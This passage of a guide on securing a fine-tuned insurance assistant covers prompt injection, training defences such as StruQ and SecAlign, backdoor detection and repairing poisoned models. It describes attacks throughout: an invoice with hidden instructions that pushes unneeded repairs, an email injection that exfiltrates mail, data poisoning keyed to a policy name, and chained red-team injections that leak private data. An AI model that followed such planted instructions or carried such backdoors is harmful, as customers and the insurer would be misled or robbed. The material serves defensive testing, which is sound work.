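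Closing this exit point protects only closed models. Anyone can download the insurer's open-weight base model and calculate its losses without asking a provider.

### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027. Two of the models they can tune, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, shut down on January 14 along with all their tuned versions, so a customer who tuned one just before the deadline would have about a week to use it.

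Other large providers still sell the service:

- **Google** lets customers tune Gemini models, and the sample code in its guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* adds several sizes of Gemma 4, its open-weight family.
- **Amazon** offers its own Nova models and Meta's Llama 3 models. The only Anthropic model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. In February 2026 Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).
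- **Microsoft** was promoting fine-tuning on its Foundry platform in Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), published in February, three months before OpenAI's first restriction.

Open-weight models make up much of what remains. Screening matters less for these because customers can run a rejected training job on rented machines instead.

The insurer has few ways to check on a provider in return. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and evaluated 50 defences. They found that customers need a provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. Only 13.3% of the attention in those studies went to accountability, availability, cost and what they call service integrity, which includes whether the provider is running the model the customer paid for. If a provider replaced the insurer's tuned model with a compressed copy to save money,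 the insurer's June test results would describe a model its customers no longer used.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Once the assistant is live, outsiders can attack it with text alone. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat box. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in something the assistant will read later, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output.

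Labunets and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant reads the message and also sends the user's emails to the attacker. The user may never see the instructions.

A dishonest garage could attack the insurer's customers by hiding text in a repair invoice. When a customer uploads the invoice and asks whether the policy covers the work, the hidden text makes the assistant recommend an expensive extra repair. A security team that read only the customer's messages would miss the attack, so the application also needs to log the documents the model receives.

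Labunets and colleagues express a successful injection as a relation between two replies:

Model(trusted text + attacker's text) ≈ Model(attacker's text)

The model replies roughly as it would if the insurer's instructions and the customer's question weren't there. A jailbreak also works through text, but it is meant to get the model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. An injection can succeed without the model doing anything that looks harmful. For example, refunding £20 is a normal action for the assistant and is wrong here only because of the circumstances.

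### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose the insurer's website looks up a policy by pasting whatever surname a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection, and it has a dependable fix. The program sends the command with a blank in place of the surname, and fills in the blank only after the database has interpreted the command. The database then treats anything in the blank as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

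The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks misleads people into expecting a similar fix. Because a language model has no firm internal division between instructions and data, the NCSC concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It recommends treating a model as a confusable deputy, meaning a component that someone without its authority can trick into using that authority.

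Zhou and colleagues come to a similar view. They divide a hosted model service into parts with five trust boundaries between them. The boundary that separates developer instructions, user input and third-party content from one another is the only one of the five with no enforcement point in current models.

Chat formats put special markers around the system prompt and each person's messages. Only training makes a model likely to treat these markers as boundaries. Unlike a database, which applies its rule to every input, a model can respond to the markers differently depending on the surrounding text.

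### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to respect such markers. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a method with three steps:

1. The application puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them.
2. A filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so a document can't imitate the start of a new instruction.
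3. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which some of the data contains a stray instruction. The target answer responds only to the trusted instruction.

One example might ask for a summary of an invoice that contains the sentence "Write a poem about the sea". The target is a summary with no poem. After enough varied examples, the model tends to treat instructions in the data part as text to summarise.

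*SecAlign*, a successor that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also published in 2024, uses preference fine-tuning. Here the summary is the good answer and the poem is the bad one. Training increases the margin between them:

Margin = log[p(good) / p₀(good)] − log[p(bad) / p₀(bad)]

In this formula, p is the current model's probability for an answer and p₀ is the starting model's. Suppose training raises the summary's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the poem's from 0.3 to 0.03. The margin is then ln 1.5 − ln 0.1 = 0.41 + 2.30 = 2.71. Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios affect the margin. Most of the margin comes from making the poem less likely. StruQ trains only on the good answer, so it lowers the probability of the bad one less directly.

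In tests their developers reported in 2025, both methods cut the success rate of simple, handwritten attacks to close to 0%. Against stronger, computer-optimised attacks, SecAlign kept the success rate below 15% on all five models tested, less than a quarter of the rate with the best earlier defence. Meta has since released open-weight models with a version of SecAlign built in.

Later tests were much less favourable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. After a developer has tested a defence against known attacks, an attacker can still study it and keep trying. Training makes a model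 less likely to obey injected instructions across the training examples, but it does not reduce that probability to zero for all other text.

These methods also assume that the user's request is trustworthy. They can help against an injection in the garage's invoice, which belongs in the data part of the prompt, but they don't address one that a policyholder types into the chat box, because the model is supposed to follow the policyholder's requests.

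The insurer could lose some of the protection by fine-tuning the defended model on its own archive, much as fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. To preserve it, the insurer would need to keep the same markers in its training examples and include some documents with stray instructions. Even then, the defense would make attacks less likely to succeed but would not limit what attackers can do. It is still worth having because it should stop a garage owner who copies a known injection from the internet, but the insurer shouldn't treat it as a reason to let the assistant make large payments.

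### What the refund tool can be made to do

Rules in the payment function apply no matter what the model writes, but some protect the insurer far better than others. Suppose a policyholder with one policy gets the assistant to send 1,000 undeserved refund requests.

| Rule in the payment function | Most the policyholder can gain |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever amounts the model writes |
| At most £20 per refund | £20,000 |
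| At most £20, and one refund per policy | £20 |
| The same, and only for a fee that the billing record shows twice | £0 |

The first limit does little without a limit on the number of payments. The last rule removes the model from the payment decision, so the model only has to recognise that the customer wants a refund. The function then takes the policy number from the login session, checks the billing record and pays only if the customer was charged twice. Customers with other good reasons for a refund would have to wait for a member of staff.

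Per-policy refund limits don't cap the total loss when an indirect injection reaches many customers. If 5,000 people uploaded copies of a tampered form and each upload triggered a £20 refund, the insurer would lose £100,000. The insurer could limit that loss by requiring staff approval once refunds across all policies reached £1,000 in a day. An attacker could still use up that allowance each morning and delay everyone else's refunds, but this availability problem would be less serious than the large financial loss.

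The NCSC suggests that a model's privileges should fall to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. When the assistant reads a garage's invoice, it should be able to do only what the garage could do, which doesn't include requesting refunds. The application can enforce this by withdrawing the refund tool whenever an outside document is in the prompt. But a customer who was charged twice may well upload a bank statement as proof and so lose access to the tool. The insurer could have the application ask staff to confirm these refunds, or use a separate model without tools to extract the dates and amounts from the statement. If it uses a separate model, ordinary code should check that the model's output contains only dates and amounts before passing it on.

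Permissions can't control what the assistant tells a customer, though. Even an assistant with no tools could give bad advice about repairs because of the garage's invoice.

### Servers that anyone can reach

All these controls work only if requests pass through the insurer's application. The serving software behind it also accepts requests at a network address, called an endpoint. If that endpoint is open to the internet, an attacker can send text straight to the model, bypassing the system prompt, usage limit and output filter. Some serving programs also return token probabilities, which the chat page hides and membership inference relies on.

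Many organisations seem to leave such endpoints open. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate to check who was making a web request. Mysterium sells a privacy service and benefits from publicity about exposed systems. The total also doesn't show how many of the endpoints served private models or held anything worth stealing.

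According to Tailscale, which sells private networking, a smaller but more detailed scan by Cisco's Talos security team found just over 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. About 20% were hosting models that strangers could use. The rest had no models available, but strangers could still manipulate them, including by uploading untrusted models. The two scans covered different software, so the larger number isn't evidence that exposure has grown.

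The conventional fix for this weakness is for the insurer to put the serving software on a private network, accept requests only from its own application and require a credential for each request. The insurer should give the interface that loads adapters a separate credential, so that someone who steals the application's credential can't also replace the model.

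## How a security team tests a fine-tuned model

The security team has to find out how the June assistant behaves before customers do, because the private network and capped refund tool only limit what an attacker can do to the insurer. The team decides what to protect, lists what it is testing, checks the files and the data, attacks the model, and then attacks the whole application. The quick checks come first because any of them can end the assessment early. For example, if a downloaded file contains unexpected code, the team can stop there instead of spending a week measuring refusals.

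### Scope and threat model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes over 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out up to October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of the products were models and the rest were apps, features, plugins and copilots. About three-quarters of the work therefore concerned models inside other software, as in the insurer's case.

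The red team describes each test by the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards. One impact the insurer fears is that customers give up valid claims, so the team asks who could make the assistant deny cover, and how. The contractor could do it by editing replies in the archive, because nobody approves the edits. A team that started from a list of popular jailbreaks might never test the archive.

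The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. In one operation, the testers played users in emotional distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it than when someone has worked to extract it. An insurer hears from bereaved customers every day, so the scope of its testing should include them.

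The model's abilities also affect the scope of testing. A small model that can't read a particular encoding won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing many such attacks would waste time. The insurer could send a few trial messages to find out whether its 8-billion-weight model can read the encoding.

Li and colleagues list persistence among the goals of an attacker who targets fine-tuned models, meaning that the planted behaviour survives further training or merging. The insurer retrains its model regularly, so if a suspicious behaviour disappears after one training run, the security team should test for it again after the next.

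### Inventory, files and data

The team then freezes a release candidate, which consists of the base model's exact revision, the June adapter, the compressed file that the server will load, the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the permissions of each tool. Test results apply only to that combination. If an engineer later changes the system prompt, the team has to repeat the tests that depend on it.

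File scanners can look for code in the model files, but the team also has to check ordinary software. In one Microsoft operation, a video-processing application used an outdated version of a common media component. A crafted video file could make the service contact internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. The flaw was unrelated to any model, and the developers fixed it in a conventional way, by updating the component and isolating it from the network. The program that opens customers' uploaded invoices needs the same check.

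The insurer already knows what its policies cover, which gives it an advantage in the data review over someone who downloads a public dataset. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 archived conversations contain an answer about cover. A program can compare each answer with the insurer's table of policies and pass the mismatches to a person. Suppose it finds 250 mismatches. If 150 are honest mistakes scattered across many policies and 100 concern a single home policy, the contractor's edits stand out. This check works only for facts that the insurer has recorded somewhere the contractor can't edit.

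### The same attacks before and after tuning

The team next runs the same attacks on the base model and the tuned model, using the same system prompt and settings. The team can't rely on the base model's results alone, because fine-tuning can activate planted behaviour or accidentally weaken refusals.

Suppose 12 of 600 attacks succeed against the base model (2%) and 39 of 600 succeed against the tuned model (6.5%). The rise is 4.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one such test to another, is:

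√(0.02 × 0.98 / 600 + 0.065 × 0.935 / 600) = 0.0116

The 95% interval is the rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.2 to 6.8 points. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rise. Zero lies well outside this interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

The calculation treats the 600 attacks as separate pieces of evidence, which they rarely are. Suppose the team wrote 30 attack ideas and reworded each one 20 times. If one wording works, the other 19 are more likely to work too. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

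Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wordings per idea, and ρ (rho) measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the interval widens by a factor of 1.7, its square root. The rise could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.4 points. Thirty more ideas would help the team more than another 600 rewordings of the existing ones.

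The team should also record the result of each attack separately. At least 27 attacks that used to fail now succeed, and the list of them is more useful than the percentage. If 20 of them are requests for help with a false claim, the engineers know what kind of safety examples to add.

A clean result has limits too. If none of the 600 attacks had succeeded, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate with at least a 5% chance of producing 600 failures in a row is the solution of:

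(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts. A convenient approximation is three divided by the number of tests.

### From one attempt to fifty

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At 6.5% per attempt, it is about 97%.

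Real attempts are not independent, so these figures can be too high or too low, and the insurer shouldn't treat the 64% as a forecast. Suppose 12 of the 600 prompts work every time and the other 588 never do. Someone who picks one at random and sends it 50 times has a 2% chance of success, not 64%. But an attacker who reads the refusals and changes the wording can do much better than 64%. Once an attack works, the attacker can publish it, and the next person succeeds on the first attempt.

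### How a score can mislead

Few teams have time to read thousands of replies, so most use an automated judge, often another language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Judging whether a reply misstates an exclusion in a home insurance policy also takes specialist knowledge.

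Even a fairly good judge can distort the measured success rate when few attacks succeed. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 3% of failed ones.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 12 | 39 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 11.4 | 37.1 |
| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 4.8% | 9.0% |

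The real rate more than tripled, but the measured rate didn't even double. For the base model, most of the flagged attacks had failed. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

True rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the base model this gives (0.048 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or about 0.02. The correction assumes the judge errs equally often on both models. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so people should label a sample of replies from each model.

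In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful queries and three automated judges. The attack success rate changed when they had the same replies judged again with a different description of the harmful behaviour. They conclude that a success rate applies to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, prompts and judge, and that researchers should report all five.

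They also found that a low attack success rate can mean that a model failed to carry out a complicated request rather than refused it. Fine-tuning can cause such failures by damaging a model's general ability. If the June assistant appears to resist an attack that asks it to decode a message, the team should check whether it can still decode harmless ones.

Sampling settings can completely hide a weakness. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Many testers set it to zero to make results easier to repeat, so the software always picks the most likely token. If a model starts a refusal with a probability of 0.9 and a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1, the test will show a refusal every time. With ordinary sampling, about one reply in ten will start a harmful answer. The insurer should test with the settings its customers will get and send each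 important prompt many times. When Microsoft's red team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times.

A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful the more the team uses it. Once engineers have repaired the model against the 600 attacks, its score on them mostly shows that the repair worked on those attacks. The team therefore needs a second set that nobody uses for repairs. Even that set can't adapt to the model's defences, unlike the attacks that defeated most of 12 published prompt defences.

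### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks save a team from writing every test itself and let it compare models. But *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in what three leading benchmarks test. The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, arranged 507 attack types in a grid of 24 cells, and then placed the benchmarks in the same grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets: bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. Its six columns are techniques, such as persuasion, disguised text and indirect injection.

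| Benchmark | What it contains | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 attack methods, 510 harmful behaviours | 4, two of them partly |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases of indirect injection | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 629 cases in simulated agent tasks | The same 2 |

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four if partial coverage doesn't count. Three more benchmarks added no new cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same cells and HarmBench overlaps with neither, although the paper describes all three as not overlapping.

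The 25% figure gives all 24 cells equal weight, but the six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types. Iyer and colleagues reject weighting cells by their number of attack types because it would favor benchmarks that test whatever researchers have studied most. That objection is fair, but equal weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since five cells contain no attack types and InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover one of those five.

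The empty row and column are stronger evidence of gaps in coverage than the percentage. None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service (the empty row), although one published attack made a model generate 46 times as many tokens as usual. None tests attacks through a model's internals (the empty column), which include membership inference. An insurer that pays for computation and stores medical details needs both kinds of test.

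For a fine-tuned model the gap may be even wider, because the audit excludes attacks on training, of which the researchers' software found 414 types. The insurer could run all six benchmarks and learn nothing about whether someone had poisoned its archive.

### Why random tests miss backdoors

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt per million. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts include it is:

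1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

To have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, the team would need about three million prompts, and it would still have to recognise the bad reply. The attacker already knows the trigger and can use it whenever they like.

The odds improve if inputs other than the exact trigger also activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested models with fragments of the planted trigger. In one 270-million-weight model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, three of the trigger's five tokens were often enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. If such variants made activation a hundred times as common, 10,000 random prompts would have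 a 63% chance of including at least one that activates the backdoor.

However, the team can't count on a backdoored model responding to phrases that only resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Llama model, which was the same size, usually didn't. How close a phrase must be to the trigger seems to depend on the model and on how the attacker trained it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also consist of several short strings spread over a conversation. A test that sends one message at a time would never include the whole trigger.

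Random sampling is also the wrong method for finding a trigger like the contractor's, which is the name of a real policy, because the insurer can test every policy it sells. If it sells 60 and customers ask about 40 kinds of loss, 2,400 questions cover every combination, and the insurer can check the answers against its policy table. This test would find his false answers about water damage even if no one suspected him, but it wouldn't find a backdoor that responds to a meaningless phrase.

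### Recovering triggers from the model

For finding triggers that are meaningless phrases, the most practical recent method is probably the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but no model training and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

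1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output reproduces training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in this output.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its replies become less varied, and they differ from its usual replies.
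4. It ranks the fragments and decides whether the model is likely to contain a backdoor.

The loss of variety is a fall in entropy. If a model has ten equally likely replies, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If a trigger raises the probability of one reply to 0.99 and the other nine split the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.08.

Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some trained with LoRA. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

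The detection rate is impressive for a method that starts with so little information. The false-alarm result is less informative, because zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. If the insurer scanned 100 clean adapters, it might see anywhere from zero to about 20 false alarms.

Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an API, so customers of a closed fine-tuning service can't use it. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and that its developers haven't tried it on models that handle images or sound. The contractor's backdoor would probably be hard for the scanner to detect, because his trigger is an ordinary policy name and the planted answer looks like any other answer about cover.

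The scanner's central assumption, that a backdoored model memorises training examples, doesn't always hold either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of memorised examples in the researchers' own backdoored model. Their method needs more access than the scanner but doesn't rely on memorisation. The tester takes a second model that they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts triggers it. The tester then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and looks for the ones on which they differ most.

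Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on models mostly around the size of the insurer's. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required two conditions at once (7.0 against 3.7). Across eight backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. They also report that an attacker who trained a backdoor to evade the method had to weaken the backdoor.

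The wider range of prompts has to include something close to the trigger. Another model wrote most of these prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers also asked for a few topics close to them, reasoning that any large collection would contain such topics. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a random string. The insurer could use its own base model as the clean one, if it trusts that model, and include every policy name among the prompts. It would get a ranked list that someone would have to read and judge.

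Other methods help at different points in an investigation:

- **The behaviour is known but the trigger isn't.** A customer complaint could leave the insurer in this position. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.
- **The trigger is known.** *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly by examining the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But the internal features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.
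- **The model is already running.** *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that recognised from internal activity when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families.
- **The adapter is for an image model.** *TokenScanner* (2026) searches the whole vocabulary for words that set off a backdoor in text-to-image LoRA adapters.

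### Attacking the whole application

An application can be insecure even when its model scores well on tests. In one operation, Microsoft's red team used prompt injection in a less widely used language to find the names of internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would have missed this attack, because the damage depended on what the rest of the system allowed.

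Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as attacks computed from a model's weights, and sometimes better. One vision model usually refused harmful requests when they were typed but often complied when the same requests appeared in an image. If the insurer's assistant accepts photographs of damage, the testers should try putting instructions in them. They should also test every language customers use. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3.5 models, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but fine-tuning on mostly English conversations could change that.

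Suppose the insurer's testers upload 200 invoices containing hidden instructions. The assistant requests 14 refunds, and the payment function pays none of them. The team should record both numbers. The 14 requests (7%) show that the model is easy to mislead. Zero payments in 200 attempts is still consistent with a true payment rate of 1.5%. But the team can also read the payment function and confirm that it pays only when the billing record shows a duplicate fee, which is much better evidence than the 200 attempts.

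Software can generate and run thousands of variations of an attack. Microsoft's red team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to do this and found that it covered far more risks than manual testing. People still have to decide which harms matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of the system, and judge answers on specialist subjects.

After each round, the engineers fix the problems the testers found, and the testers try again. They need to repeat old tests as well as run new ones, because Hong and colleagues found that a defence can turn a previously safe reply into a harmful one. A supplier's own test results are a weak substitute for this work. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on live commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

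A manager learns very little from "we red-teamed it" without the scope, effort and findings. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A useful report would state, for example, that two testers spent ten days on the chat box, invoices and refund tool but didn't test the hosted training account, and would describe what they achieved.

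### A release rule

The insurer should write its release rule before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to choose a rule that lets it release the model on schedule. The numbers below are invented, but a team could defend a rule like this.

| Subject | What blocks the release |
|---|---|
| Files | Any difference between the files tested and the files to deploy |
| Money and customer records | One attack that gets past a limit enforced by code |
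| Answers about cover | Any repeated error in the 2,400 policy questions |
| Attack success | A 95% interval for the rise over the base model that reaches above 2 points, on attacks not used for repairs |
| Harmless requests | A 95% interval for the rise in refusals that reaches above 2 points |
| Backdoor scan | An alarm that nobody has explained |
| Red team | An unresolved finding with a high severity score |

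The June candidate fails on attack success because its interval reaches 6.8 points. Suppose the engineers add safety examples and retrain. Of 600 fresh attacks, 12 succeed against the base model and 15 against the retrained model. The rise is half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The candidate still fails narrowly, because the test was too small to rule out a rise of more than 2 points. If the team runs 2,400 fresh attacks and finds the same rates, the interval shrinks to between −0.3 and 1.3, and the candidate passes.

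Many teams would instead block a release only if the rise were statistically significant. Under that rule the repaired model would have passed after 600 attacks, and a team could make passing easier by testing less. Requiring the whole interval to be below a limit gives the team a reason to test more. The limit of 2 points is a business decision. It might be acceptable when a successful attack produces a rude reply, but far too high when it reveals a medical history. This is why one breach of a coded limit blocks the release.

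If the model passes the rule, the insurer must also monitor it. The team keeps the May adapter ready so that it can switch back within minutes. It logs each reply with the documents and tool results the model received, and limits who can read those logs. Every week it runs a fixed set of attacks on the live system and compares a sample of answers about insurance cover with the policy table. The team retests the candidate whenever it gets a new adapter, compressed file, template or tool permission.

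Monitoring can find some problems that testing missed. At 5,000 prompts a day, an input that occurs once in a million prompts will appear about once every 200 days. But someone has to notice the model's reply, and a trigger that only the attacker knows will appear when the attacker chooses to use it.

Passing under this rule shows only that, with these files and settings, the tuned model was not much easier to attack than the base model by the methods the team tried, and that code blocked the worst known outcomes. It doesn't show how the assistant would respond to an untried attack, or to the same attacks after the next training run. The comparison with the base model also can't reveal a fault that both models share. If someone had planted a backdoor in the base model before the insurer downloaded it, and the attacks didn't include its trigger, they could succeed equally often against both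 models and the candidate could pass.

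## Fixing, disclosing and assigning responsibility for model flaws

Suppose the insurer released the June assistant without checking its answers about cover. In August a customer complains that the assistant wrongly told her that her home policy excludes water damage. In the same week, a tester finds that the policy search on the insurer's website is open to SQL injection. Engineers have fixed SQL injections for decades, but much of their practice depends on locating a flaw in the code, and the contractor's poisoned answer has no location there.

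### Finding the cause

The tester's input makes the site return other customers' policies every time. An engineer traces the request through the logs to the line that builds the database command. Anyone who reads that line can see why the attack works, and a search for similar lines will find other places with the same mistake.

To reproduce the false answer, the team needs the exact files and settings that produced it. Even then, the model's answers vary, and perhaps 46 of 50 attempts produce the false one. If a provider hosted the model, the team might not be able to reproduce the answer at all. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may no longer be reproducible after the provider changes something.

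The team then looks for the cause and finds no faulty line. In simplified form, one training pass does this:

Final weights = starting weights − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₆₂₅)

Here η is the learning rate and each g is the average gradient for a batch of 32 conversations. If the contractor altered 100 of the 20,000 conversations, about 93 of the 625 batches contain at least one of them. Those batches adjust the same 44 million numbers as all the others. Saving every gradient and subtracting the contractor's share wouldn't work either, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. If step 10 had not included an altered conversation, every later step would have been different.

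The closest equivalent to a faulty line of code is the contractor's 100 changes to the archive, which the team can trace through the edit history. The team can only suspect that those changes caused the false answer until it retrains the model without them and the answer disappears. When training on harmless conversations weakens a model's refusals, the archive may contain no wrong conversations at all.

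### Five ways to repair the assistant

The engineer fixes the website by changing a few lines of code. The insurer has five options for fixing the assistant, and they differ widely in how much the team can prove afterwards.

A rollback to the May adapter takes minutes, and the team already has test results for it. But that adapter is free of the contractor's edits only if he started editing after the team copied the May training data. A rollback also restores any faults that the June run fixed, and it does not remove a backdoor in the base model, which both adapters share.

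Retraining without the suspect data gives the best evidence that the flaw is gone. If the engineers start from the base model rather than the June adapter, the new adapter can't have learned anything from the removed conversations. If the contractor edited 3,000 conversations, the cautious choice is to remove all of them, even though this discards 15% of the archive to get rid of 100 false replies. The evidence covers only the data the team removed, so a second dishonest editor's changes elsewhere in the archive would remain.

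The computation is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a conversation averages 500 tokens and the insurer makes three passes over the full archive, the run needs:

6 × 8 billion weights × 30 million tokens = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could repeat the fine-tuning in an hour. Most of the work is reviewing the data and repeating the release tests. But if the base model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3, repeating that run would take 500,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning.

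With further tuning, the team keeps the June adapter and trains it on, say, 200 correct answers about the affected policy. This also takes minutes, but afterwards the team knows only that the model correctly answers the questions they tested. The old link between the policy's name and the false answer may survive, as a backdoor did in one of the models Li and colleagues tried to repair.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records without training again from the start. A simple version trains the model to lower this quantity:

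Loss on the conversations to keep − λ × loss on the conversations to forget

The constant λ sets how strongly the model moves away from the forgotten conversations. Raising the loss on the false "no" makes that reply less likely, though the correct "yes" still has to come from the conversations that the insurer keeps. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model that never saw the altered records:

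Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≈ Pr[retrained model ∈ S], for every set S of possible models

An insurer can check whether unlearning worked by retraining the model, but then it no longer needs the unlearned one. Unlearning makes more sense for a developer that can't afford to repeat pre-training. Compressing the model may also undo the unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.31 and the insurer then rounds weights to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.3, as it would have without unlearning.

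To make exact removal of a record's influence possible, the insurer could split the archive into ten parts, train a separate adapter on each and combine their answers. Removing a record would then mean retraining only the adapter trained on it, although running ten adapters takes more computation than running one. This works well when a customer asks the insurer to delete one conversation. It would hardly help against the contractor, because 100 edits scattered at random would almost certainly reach all ten parts.

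An external filter does not change the model. The application could block any reply that says the affected policy excludes water damage. An engineer can write that rule in an afternoon and prove how it handles a given text, but cannot prove that it recognises every wording, so a customer who asks about a burst pipe might still get the false answer. For questions about cover, it would be better for the application to show the wording from the policy table without using the model.

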